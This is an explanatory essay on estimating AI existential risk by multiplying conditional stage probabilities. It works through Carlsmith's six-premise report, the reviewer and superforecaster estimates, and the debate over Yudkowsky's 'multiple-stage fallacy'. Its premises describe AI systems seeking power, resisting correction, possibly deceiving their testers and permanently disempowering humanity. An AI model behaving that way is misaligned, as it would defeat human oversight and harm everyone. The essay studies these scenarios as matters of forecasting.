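# Multiplying Stage Probabilities to Estimate AI Existential Risk: Legitimate Method or Rhetorical Device

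## The arithmetic of multiplying stages, and what is in dispute

People who estimate the existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) often split the catastrophe into stages. They ask how likely it is that someone builds a sufficiently powerful AI, how likely such an AI is to have dangerous goals, and how likely it is that nobody stops it, then multiply the probabilities. Defenders regard this as ordinary risk analysis, open to misuse like any other method. Critics hold that the format itself biases the estimate downward, or that it lets an author choose the answer by choosing the stages.

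*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. A reviewer who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog disagreed, and estimated the risk by multiplying the probabilities of five stages, which Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, laid out in a reply. The reviewer put 0.9 on people ever building such systems, 0.3 on ordinary training failing to make them safe, 0.3 on better methods failing too, 0.4 on nobody catching the danger and shutting the systems down, and 0.8 on the AI then being able to kill or disempower everyone. The product is about 0.026, or 2.6%. The reviewer offered this figure against Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty, but he also called it an insane risk to run, well above a person's chance of dying in a car accident.

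Other multiplied estimates have had a plainer purpose. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne multiplied the chances that four protections fail, and warned that the risk of humanity's destruction is at least 5%. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten steps to reach a 0.4% chance that AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less will arrive by 2043. They were writing for a prize contest and wanted to lower the judges' probabilities, which ranged from roughly 10% to 45%. Readers deciding how much caution AI deserves will meet both kinds of estimate, which use the same arithmetic.

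### Catastrophe, credence and conditional probability

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently and drastically reduces the potential value of humanity's future. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains why the definition can't simply be extinction. If a totalitarian regime used advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and kept most future people in misery, that would be among the worst outcomes even though the species survived. Extinction is also bound to happen eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the concern is premature extinction.

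Authors differ on what counts as doom, and their definitions affect the estimated probability. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilization, and the permanent loss of human influence over the future. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but exclude a world in which AI holds political power while people still run their private lives. As they point out, a stricter definition of doom has a lower probability. The estimate also depends on the period covered. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, whereas many forecasts stop within this century. Two products of stage probabilities are comparable only if they concern the same outcome over the same period.

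The probabilities in these estimates are credences, or degrees of belief, because we have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. For example, someone who is 80% confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it (*Bayesian Epistemology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Credences are personal, but most Bayesian philosophers, who study how degrees of belief should fit together and respond to evidence, hold that they must obey the rules of probability. A standard argument for this uses bets. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, and is willing to bet accordingly. She will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. She then spends $105 on the two tickets and collects $100 whatever happens. Critics object that a person may dislike betting and refuse both tickets,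 but the example still shows how credences that break the rules can lead to bets that together guarantee a loss.

A conditional probability, written P(B|A), is the probability of B assuming that A is true. It does not imply that A causes B, or that A will happen. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought war was more likely in a world on course for transformative AI than it was overall, because a rival state might lash out at the country in the lead. They also expected chip factories and power plants to be built far faster in such a world than they would otherwise have predicted. A staged estimate needs figures that take the assumption into account in this way.

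### The chain rule

The formula for multiplying stages follows in two steps from the usual definition of conditional probability:

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided that P(A) is not zero.

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). Now treat "A and B" as a single claim and add a third claim, C, in the same way. The result is the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

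The pattern continues for any number of claims. It is a theorem, and it holds even when the stages are dependent, meaning that the truth of one changes the probability of others. Sienicki and Sienicki note this when they use the two-stage version. For example, the chance of drawing three aces in a row from a full pack, without putting any back, is 4/52 × 3/51 × 2/50, or 1 in 5,525. Each draw depends on the earlier ones, and each factor already takes them into account. Someone who used 4/52 for all three draws would get the wrong answer, 1 in 2,197, because the second and third inputs would be wrong.

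Order makes no difference to the product either, though it changes the factors. Suppose A has probability 0.8, and B has probability 0.5 if A is true and 0.25 if A is false. Taking A first gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If B comes first, its overall probability is 0.45 and the probability of A given B is about 0.89, so the product is again 0.40. An author can therefore choose whichever order makes the questions easiest to answer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention that some of their ten steps might make more sense in a different order, for instance asking whether the world avoids wars and pandemics before asking whether chip production grows fast enough.

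### Why the product is a lower bound

The chain rule gives the probability that all the listed stages happen. That is the probability of the catastrophe only if the catastrophe cannot happen in any other way. In general it has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe and every stage happens) + P(catastrophe and at least one stage does not happen).

The total probability of catastrophe is the probability that it happens through all the stages plus the probability that it happens some other way. If the stages together amount to the catastrophe, the product of their conditional probabilities equals the first of these. The second cannot be negative, so the product is a lower bound on the total.

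Suppose three stages have probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, each conditional on the earlier stages having occurred. Of 1,000 equally likely futures, 800 pass the first stage, 400 of those pass the second, and 200 pass all three, so the product is 0.20. In the other 800 futures, at least one stage fails. If the catastrophe happens by some other route in one in eight of these, that adds 100 futures, and the total probability is 0.30. An author who reports 0.20 as the total risk is in effect assuming that the catastrophe never happens by another route.

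Sienicki and Sienicki multiply the probability of a civilization-scale disaster by the probability that it ends in one of their existential endpoints, then add a separate term for endpoints reached without any such disaster, such as a slow and permanent loss of human control. They write that this term can be left out only by explicitly assuming it is zero. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), likewise describes estimates built from his premises as lower bounds. The reviewer's 2.6% covers only catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests. Harms notes that the reviewer separately put the risk from people misusing AI at about 8%. If the two risks do not overlap, they total nearly 11%, about four times the 2.6% figure.

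The product is guaranteed to be a lower bound only if the stage probabilities are correct, so a published product can still be too high. Suppose the third stage in the example should have been 0.1 instead of 0.5. The product would fall to 0.04, and the other route, at one in eight of the remaining 0.96, would add 0.12, for a total of 0.16. The published 0.20 would then be too high, even though it omits the other route.

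### Conjunctive and disjunctive decompositions

A conjunctive decomposition estimates an outcome's probability by multiplying the conditional probabilities of stages that are all assumed to be necessary, so the result can't exceed the probability of the least likely stage. In a disjunctive decomposition, any one of several routes is enough, so the outcome is at least as probable as the most likely route. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives Carlsmith and Soares as examples of the conjunctive and disjunctive kinds, respectively. It treats both kinds as simplifications, because a real disaster may result from two conditions together or from a third alone.

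Mixed models are easy to write down. One appears in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), where "p(doom)" is the common shorthand for the probability that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity:

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4.

Let p1 be the probability that transformative AI arrives and p2 the probability that AI then takes over. After a takeover, humanity can be lost through one failure, with probability p3, or, if that failure does not occur, through another, with probability p4. Only an AI that is both well aligned and willing to accept correction avoids both failures. The probability of each route is the product of the probabilities along it, and the total risk is the sum of the two routes. With every input at one half, the first route contributes 0.125 and the second 0.0625, so a model with only the first route would miss a third of the total.

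The two forms are also linked by negation. "A and B and C" is false if any one of the three is false, so its negation is the disjunction "not-A or not-B or not-C". In the example above, the first stage fails with probability 0.2, the second is the first to fail with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the third is the first to fail with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. The chance that some listed stage fails is therefore 0.8, which is 1 minus the 0.20 chance that none does. The chance that no catastrophe occurs is lower, at 0.7, because catastrophe can also happen by the other route.

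An author can therefore start from survival instead of doom. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways humanity could survive: science never produces extremely powerful AI, people ban it, its goals turn out to be compatible with human survival, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Doom requires all four to fail. If each has an even chance of failing once the others have failed, the risk is 6.25%. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a 2026 post, applies the same method to eleven claims collected by the debate host Liron Shapira, including that AI cannot go far beyond human intelligence and that AI will not try to conquer the universe. Anyone who denies doom must accept at least one of the eleven. The post multiplies probabilities to get about a 42% chance that all eleven are false, then averages this with the much lower figure from a panel of skilled forecasters to get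 17.42%.

A calculation that starts from the ways humanity could survive gives an upper bound on the probability of doom, whereas one that starts from what doom requires gives a lower bound. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, a commentary on Cappelen and colleagues, Leonard Dung points out that their product includes futures in which all four protections fail but humanity survives for a reason nobody listed. Dung's example is a world of many powerful AI systems, none aligned with human goals, that keep one another in check. Cappelen and colleagues had mentioned this possibility and counted it under the detection and disabling of dangerous systems. Dung seems right to reply that this settles little, because the estimate improves only if the author had the possibility in mind when choosing the number.

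He recommends doing both calculations. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one calculation contains a mistake. The check takes little work, but it catches only errors large enough to make the bounds cross.

### The formula, the inputs and the audience

People arguing about staged estimates often conflate three questions: whether the formula is valid, whether people can supply good inputs for it, and how the format affects an audience.

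The formula is valid, and its critics do not deny this. Harms accuses the reviewer of the multiple-stage fallacy, Yudkowsky's name for reaching a misleadingly small probability by listing stages and multiplying their probabilities. But in the same reply, Harms agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes good. Someone who objects to a particular product therefore has to find fault with something other than the multiplication.

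Good inputs are much harder to come by. To estimate the probability of a late stage, an author has to imagine a world in which several surprising things have already happened and judge what would follow. Carlsmith doubts that people manage this fully, and he also mentions a reluctance to give any premise a very high probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warn of slipping back to unconditional probabilities and of overlooking parallel routes, though they believed they had avoided both. Overlooking a route is itself an input error, because it treats the route's probability as zero. Multiplication also magnifies disagreements about the inputs. Cappelen and colleagues compare someone who gives each of their four protections a 90% chance of working with someone who gives each 10%. The first person's estimate of the risk is one in ten thousand, and the second's is about 66%.

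An audience may respond to the format as well as to the evidence. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Cappelen and colleagues say that one advantage of starting from survival is that it puts the burden of proof on those who doubt the risk. These remarks do not measure how readers react, but they show that people who build such models expect the format to affect how the argument goes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to replace the ten numbers with their own, and predicted that they would find it difficult to get above 10%. A reader who tried and failed could not tell from that alone whether transformative AI by 2043 was improbable or whether the result was low because it was the product of ten factors.

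## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate of AI risk

Much of the debate about multiplying stage probabilities concerns a single estimate by Joseph Carlsmith. He made it public in April 2021 in the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, later issued as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* When the draft came out, Carlsmith was a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work among other causes, and his team examined the beliefs behind the foundation's funding choices. In announcing the draft, he called its views rough and unstable and said they were his own, not the foundation's.

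Carlsmith asked how likely it is that, by 2070, misaligned AI systems will have permanently taken power from humanity and destroyed most of what the future could be worth. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. He split the question into six premises, gave each a credence conditional on the ones before it, and arrived at about 5%.

### APS systems

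The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have three properties. "Advanced capability" means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. "Agentic planning" means making and carrying out plans to pursue objectives, using a model of the world. "Strategic awareness" means that this model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. Carlsmith counts the Go-playing program AlphaGo as a planner without strategic awareness because it models only the board.

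These properties matter because power is useful for almost any objective, so a planner that understands its situation may have a reason to acquire power and to resist people who try to take it away. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear meltdown, which does great damage but does not work against the people cleaning it up. He sets the capability threshold fairly low, so some systems that meet it might not be very dangerous, and he asks readers to consider this when choosing their own probabilities.

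### The six premises

The first premise is that APS systems will be possible and affordable to build by 2070. Carlsmith gave it 65%, based on his own forecast of AI progress and on Open Philanthropy's research. As part of that research, Ajeya Cotra extrapolated from the human brain and from trends in machine learning, and estimated a more than 65% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Carlsmith could imagine going somewhat lower, but thought an estimate under 10% would be strangely confident.

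He gave 80% to the second premise, that there will be strong incentives to build such systems. Tasks like running a company or a research program seem to need planning and an understanding of what is going on. He used "incentives" broadly. If flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables, people have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if they would be just as happy with fireproof ones. So the premise also covers planning that arises as a by-product of the cheapest training method. The remaining 20% mainly reflected the possibility that collections of narrow systems could do the work instead. Carlsmith noted that people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities a machine will need for a given task.

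The third premise is that building APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive enough to deploy. Carlsmith gave this a 40% probability. Full alignment looks very difficult because developers select AI systems for how they behave on some measure, without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it will meet, and developers can restrict both its abilities and those situations. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many problems in advance, unless the system deceived its testers.

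The fourth premise is that some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars. Carlsmith gave this a 65% probability. If the earlier premises hold, unsafe systems are easier to build than safe ones and tempting to use, and he expected the less responsible developers to use them and put pressure on the rest. But he also expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings, and thought companies and governments would have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes.

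For the fifth premise, that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, he dropped back to 40%. A trillion dollars in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the end of human control. A disaster of that size could bring recalls, new laws or even international bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. Still, Carlsmith thought a world that had already let things go that far would be in serious trouble.

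The sixth premise is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave it 95% and admitted that he had not thought about it much. The premise could be false if the AI systems that took over created a good future, for instance because very intelligent minds tend to arrive at the same worthwhile goals, but he saw little reason to count on that.

Multiplying the six probabilities in order gives running products of 65%, 52%, 21%, 14%, 5.4% and finally 5.1%. The third and fifth premises, at 40% each, reduce the total most. Their product is 16%, compared with 32% for the other four.

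### Carlsmith's own doubts about the figure

Carlsmith regarded the product of his six probabilities as a lower bound even for the narrow outcome he was considering, because it excluded cases such as a developer releasing a dangerous system by accident, or building one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. He said he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He left out other kinds of AI catastrophe, including those in which people use AI to take power for themselves.

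Carlsmith listed three possible biases in many-step arguments: missing other routes to the outcome, treating the premises as less correlated than they are, and avoiding very high probabilities, so that each added premise lowers the result. But he also pointed out that an argument with very few premises, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many things have to go wrong. A bias in one method does not show that another is better, and some outcomes do depend on many conditions.

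Carlsmith also had two general doubts. The whole story seemed to him a very specific way for the future to go, and he thought such stories usually turn out to be wrong. He also noted that his friends and colleagues were mostly people already worried about AI. He tried to allow for both doubts in his six credences, but only hazily, so the numbers are not purely judgments about individual premises.

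The inputs were unstable too. Carlsmith's low-end numbers for the premises gave a product of about 1%, and his high-end numbers gave about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Fairly modest changes to the premises can shift the product a lot. Six premises at 61% each multiply to about 5%, and six at 86% each multiply to about 40%.

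Carlsmith gave numbers anyway because he thought vague phrases like "significant risk" were worse. Readers learn little from such phrases about what an author believes, and find little in them to disagree with. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he recalled that his team wanted to explain the foundation's reasoning so that a thoughtful outsider who did not trust the foundation could either accept it or say where it went wrong. Six separate credences suit that aim better than a single total.

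In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new credences for the premises. Raising the third and fifth from 40% to 57% would double the total, but so would many other changes, and readers cannot tell which premises he had changed his mind about. His 2025 essay, written as he left for the AI company Anthropic, does not update the six-premise calculation either. In it he wrote that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic, and he put the chance that advanced AI destroys or disempowers humanity in double digits.

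### The same argument in fewer premises

To check how format affected the estimate, Carlsmith restated the argument in an appendix using three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones (35%), and the unsafe ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is 4.6%, which he rounded to 5%.

The second figure is 35% rather than 40% because this version no longer assumes strong incentives to build the systems. Carlsmith thought that without such incentives, fewer unsafe systems would look worth deploying. Incentives and difficulty together have a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The other 0.03 must come from the 20% of cases without strong incentives, which implies that he considered the difficulty premise 15% likely in those cases.

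The two versions are not quite consistent. Dropping a required premise cannot lower the probability, so the short version should give at least the long version's 5.1%, yet it gives slightly less. The gap is far smaller than the uncertainty Carlsmith acknowledged, but it shows how hard it is to keep even a few conditional probabilities consistent.

He then reversed both versions to estimate the probability that humanity avoids the catastrophe. The short version has three ways this could happen: APS systems do not become feasible (35%); they become feasible, but safe ones are not much harder to build (65% of the remaining cases); or safe ones are much harder to build, but no catastrophic disempowerment follows (80% of the cases still left). The total is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80, or about 95%. The six-step version also gives about 95%.

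This agreement is weak evidence that the format did no harm. Carlsmith had tried to make his numbers consistent across the versions, and he said the exercise probably did little to reduce bias because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A better test would give each version to different people who had not seen the others. Carlsmith also suggested that someone might expand the argument into many more premises, but he did not attempt it.

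### What the commissioned reviewers concluded

Open Philanthropy asked a range of outsiders to review the draft and give their own probabilities, and Carlsmith collected the results in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Twelve reviewers let him publish their figures. Their overall estimates run from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares, who merged several premises because he objected to the method), with a median of about 3%. Seven were below Carlsmith's 5% and five were above it. Rohin Shah, who made his own estimate for the Alignment Newsletter before looking at Carlsmith's numbers, got 3% and later thought 4% more accurate.

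The table compares Carlsmith's credences with those of the reviewers and of professional-level forecasters who assessed the argument later. Each credence is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Range among reviewers | Forecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
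| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | under 1% to 95% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

The ranges for single premises leave out Soares's estimates for merged premises, and the range for the last premise leaves out the estimate of a reviewer who may have misread that premise.

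People with opposite views of the individual premises can arrive at similar totals. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both put the overall risk at 2%. Wallace thought there was a 10% chance of APS systems by 2070, and a 95% chance of trillion-dollar damage if the earlier premises held. The engineer put these probabilities at 90% and 10%. Evidence that APS systems were coming soon should therefore raise Wallace's estimate a lot and the engineer's very little.

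In other cases, comparing credences for each premise shows where people disagree. Leopold Aschenbrenner's estimate was 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's, but he gave the same credences to the second, third and fourth premises. The difference comes entirely from his longer timelines (25%), his greater confidence that people would correct the problem (20% for disempowerment), and his doubt that a takeover would be a catastrophe (50%). He thought that the values of systems that humans could not correct would probably be only subtly wrong, and might be better than human values.

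Two reviewers reported that multiplying their probabilities gave a lower risk than they otherwise believed. Daniel Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. In the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he attributed his greater pessimism to reasons connected with the multiple-stage fallacy. Ben Garfinkel's numbers multiply to 0.4%, and he wrote that he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. He suspected that the long chain of premises had biased him downward, even if the argument really does need them all, and Carlsmith was sympathetic to the idea. Garfinkel's surprise is more interesting because he was skeptical of the argument and had no reason to want a higher number. But the format may have either distorted his judgment or corrected a first impression that was too high.

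### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for a review by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Twenty-one took part at first, ten of them classed as AI experts. In September 2022, each worked alone and gave a probability for each premise and for the overall outcome. Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform, where the forecasters could challenge one another and other superforecasters could join in. The final figures are the medians of all participants' latest forecasts as of May 2023.

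The survey also raised the criticism of the method by asking them whether multiplying their six probabilities gave a significantly different answer from estimating the same outcome in one step, and if so, in which direction.

The final premise medians multiply to about 0.2%, while the median overall estimate was 1%. The product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' own products, so this fivefold gap does not measure how much multiplication lowers an estimate. Suppose three people give two premises the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.5 and 0.5. The median for each premise is 0.5, and those medians multiply to 0.25. But the three people's own products are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.25, with a median of 0.09, even though each person multiplied correctly. In the first round of the superforecasters' exercise, the product of the medians was also the higher figure,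 at about 0.9%, compared with a median overall estimate of 0.3%.

Comparing each forecaster's overall estimate with the product of their own six numbers is more informative. In the first round, 13 of the 21 forecasters gave an overall estimate very close to their product, so most of the overall estimates were not an independent check on the products. Of the forecasters whose two figures clearly differed, three gave a higher overall estimate and one gave a lower one. One of the three gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises and 5% overall, but their six numbers multiply to less than 0.01%. Another gave 15% overall, but their product was 0.4%. The most likely explanation is that these two answered the later questions without assuming that the earlier premises were true. If so, multiplying their answers would count the same doubts several times.

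The superforecasters also answered a broader question that did not use the six premises. Their median estimate was a 6% chance that, if artificial general intelligence exists by 2070, loss of control over it will cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. They gave a 40% chance that such AI will exist by 2070, so together the estimates imply a probability of about 2.4%. That is well above 1%, but the broader question allows 130 more years and does not require the catastrophe to follow Carlsmith's route, so the difference may have little to do with the format.

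Carlsmith did not move far toward the superforecasters' numbers. Their written arguments had not changed his mind much, and he was unsure how much to trust their forecasts of events decades away, where their record is less proven. He did become somewhat more skeptical of his own view, because he accepted that high estimates from them would have made him more confident.

### Where the disagreement lies

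The superforecasters were less worried than Carlsmith overall, but they thought APS systems more likely, the incentives stronger, and the safety problem more likely to be hard. Their medians for those three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their chance of trillion-dollar damage by 2070 comes to about 10%, not far from his 14%. Carlsmith thought that a disaster on that scale had a 40% chance of ending in permanent disempowerment, while the superforecasters' median was 5%. They disagree mainly about whether people could regain control after such a disaster, rather than about whether AI will be powerful or difficult to align.

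They also split over the last premise, which a median hides. In the first round, nine of the 21 gave at least a 95% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and eight gave 20% or less. Carlsmith regarded this as largely a question of ethics and was reluctant to defer to forecasters on it. That seems at least partly right, because a good record of predicting elections or wars does not show that someone can judge how much would be lost if humanity survived under the rule of machines.

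These comparisons work only if people understand the premises in the same way, and Carlsmith warned that his wording was too loose to guarantee that. Several reviewers asked him to clarify what he meant by strategic awareness. One superforecaster gave two complete sets of answers, each using a different definition of the term.

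## The charge that staged estimates are a fallacy

Yudkowsky objected to estimates about cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, before he named the multiple-stage fallacy. Cryonics enthusiasts on the forum LessWrong often list everything that has to go right and multiply the probabilities. They compare this to the Drake equation, which multiplies several factors to estimate how many detectable civilizations the galaxy contains. The post *How long will Alcor be around* examined one such factor, the risk that a cryonics company goes bankrupt. LessWrong users gave cryonics a 22.8% chance of success on average, but the post's author thought the true figure was at least a hundred times lower.

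Yudkowsky replied in the comments that anyone who elicits such probabilities and multiplies them is using a "Fully General Counterargument", one that makes anything look improbable. He wrote that he could make the Moon landing look impossible in the same way. He was describing people who ignore alternative routes, assume that the stages are independent, and don't warn about the bias that splitting things into parts creates. He also exempted estimates backed by "actual sampling", such as a breakdown that reports the data for a whole population. One reader asked from what date the Moon landing was supposed to look impossible. The question is fair, since a low probability might have been reasonable in 1900. The post's author added a "health warning" about psychological biases and correlated events.

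### The 2016 post

Yudkowsky gave the error its present name in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a Facebook post of March 2016. He had previously called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of thinking that two events are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. Yudkowsky complained that people take an arbitrary event, break it into apparent stages, and then use warnings about the conjunction fallacy to make it seem very unlikely.

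He described three errors. When people assume the earlier stages have happened, they do not revise their probabilities for later stages enough. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. They also tend to give middling probabilities, so each added stage lowers the product, which tempts a motivated skeptic to add more. He thought people who had read a lot about overconfidence were especially prone to giving middling probabilities, because they hesitate to say 90% even when 90% is right.

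Yudkowsky ended the post by saying that he had never used this style of reasoning and advising others not to use it either. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference page that restates the argument, quotes him calling it "a doomed methodology". The three errors alone do not justify rejecting the method altogether, since a careful author might avoid all of them.

### Silver's forecast about Trump

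Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who ran FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire votes, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. He gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each stage, which made the chance of surviving all six 1/64, or about 1.6%.

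When Yudkowsky wrote his post, Trump had passed the first four stages. The two remaining stages, at 50% each, left him with a 25% chance, but prediction markets were giving him 74%. The market figure would fit, for example, a 90% chance of getting enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning at the convention, which multiply to 72%. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had imagined the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, rather than one who had already beaten most of his rivals. He granted that a low starting probability "might not have been crazy".

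The error he identified explains only a small part of why the forecast was so low. If Silver had kept 50% for each of the first four stages and used the market's 74% for the last two together, his total would have been about 4.6%, three times his actual figure, but Trump would still have been a long shot. Most of the improbability came from the first four stages, whose combined chance was 1 in 16, and a market price from March 2016 cannot show whether that was too low.

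Comparing 25% with 74% is also a little unfair to Silver. By March, traders knew how Trump had got through the early stages, including which states he had won and who had dropped out. A forecaster in August had to average over every way he might have got through, including barely. If 25% was the right average, well-calibrated later prices would have to average 25% across all those cases, so a price of 74% or more could occur in at most about a third of them (0.25/0.74 ≈ 0.34). The market price is therefore some but not overwhelming evidence that Silver's last two numbers were too low. According to Arbital, Silver had called 50% Trump's best case at each stage, which makes the miss somewhat worse.

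Silver published a postmortem in May 2016. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports that Silver thought his biggest mistake was doing without a formal statistical model. He and his colleagues had turned their "subjective odds" into percentages, which suggested more precision than the odds had. He also said they had too little data for a proper model, because the current nomination process dates only from 1972.

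Silver now thought that Trump's starting chance should have been 10% to 12%. A reader of *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang 2016) explained the reasoning. Silver had looked at six or eight earlier candidates he considered similar to Trump, all of whom lost, and had treated their record too rigidly. If a forecaster starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, the estimated chance of success after n failures and no successes is 1/(n + 2). Six failures give 12.5%, and eight give 10%. Sam Wang, who ran a competing election forecast at Princeton, agreed about the missing model but distrusted the new number. He thought it was high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough to stay credible, and he doubted that Silver would have revised anything if Trump had lost.

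Silver and Yudkowsky both attributed the error in Silver's estimate to its inputs, but to different ones. Silver thought he had underrated Trump from the start, while Yudkowsky thought Silver had underestimated how much Trump's early victories would imply about the later stages. Neither Morris nor Wang reports that Silver blamed the multiplication.

One detail in Morris's account favors Yudkowsky. In early January 2016, Silver gave Trump a 12% or 13% chance. Iowa and New Hampshire had not yet voted, so Trump had passed two stages at most, and Silver's original estimates for the remaining stages implied a chance of no more than about 6%. Silver had evidently become more optimistic about those stages than when he first imagined Trump reaching them. New polls may explain some of the change, but it is also what we would expect if Yudkowsky is right that people learn more from watching a surprise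 than from imagining one.

### What one failed forecast can show

Yudkowsky chose this example after Silver's forecast had begun to look bad, and acknowledged that it was too late to register a disagreement in advance. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* points out that unlikely things do happen, but adds that Silver's number still seems far off. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives a 2% chance to each of fifty events should expect one of them to happen. A critic who searches afterwards for a failure can find that one and ignore the other forty-nine.

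Trump's nomination is evidence against Silver's 2% estimate, since it was six times as likely if Trump's true chance was 12% as it would be at 2%. But it is evidence against the staged method only if Silver would have given a higher number without multiplying stages, and there is reason to doubt that. The Washington Times (2016) reports him saying he had expected Trump to peak early and "flame out" like Herman Cain, a Republican candidate in the 2012 race. Comparing a candidate with past losers can produce a very low probability without any multiplication.

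A fair test would collect many staged forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, along with one-step forecasts of the same events, and see which did better. The readers who discussed Yudkowsky's post had no such comparison. One of them quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters there used the staged method "all the time" and that nobody considered it inaccurate. This is a secondhand recollection without figures, although the tournament scored those forecasters' predictions.

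### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky's harshest words were for the blogger Jeff Kaufman, whose cryonics estimate he called an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. Kaufman (2011) wrote *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* to decide whether to sign up. Cryonics would cost him about $300 a year, and he would have paid up to $10,000 a year if revival were certain, so he needed the chance of revival to be at least 3%. He listed about thirty ways the plan could fail, such as the paperwork being wrong, the company going bankrupt, or people in the future having no interest in reviving him. His estimated chance of success was below that threshold, and he did not sign up.

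Kaufman answered the accusations one at a time in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He replied to the charge that he had multiplied unconditional probabilities by pointing to a footnote in the original post, where he had said that each figure assumed none of the earlier failures had occurred. His probability that the company would go bankrupt, for example, assumed that society had not already collapsed. Other cryonics estimates do make this mistake. Merkle, in *Will Cryonics Work?*, complains of people who multiply the probability that civilization survives by the probability that the cryonics organization survives, as though the two were independent.

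Kaufman agreed that it is hard to imagine a series of surprises and fully absorb what they would imply. He had tried to do so when, for instance, he judged that simulating his brain was unlikely to be too expensive, because a world that had got that far would probably have cheap, powerful computers. But he called the difficulty "a real downside" and a reason to take such predictions less seriously. A reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested an implication Kaufman might have missed. If people managed to freeze him and keep him frozen for a very long time, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a big, successful industry, which would improve the odds at nearly every later stage.

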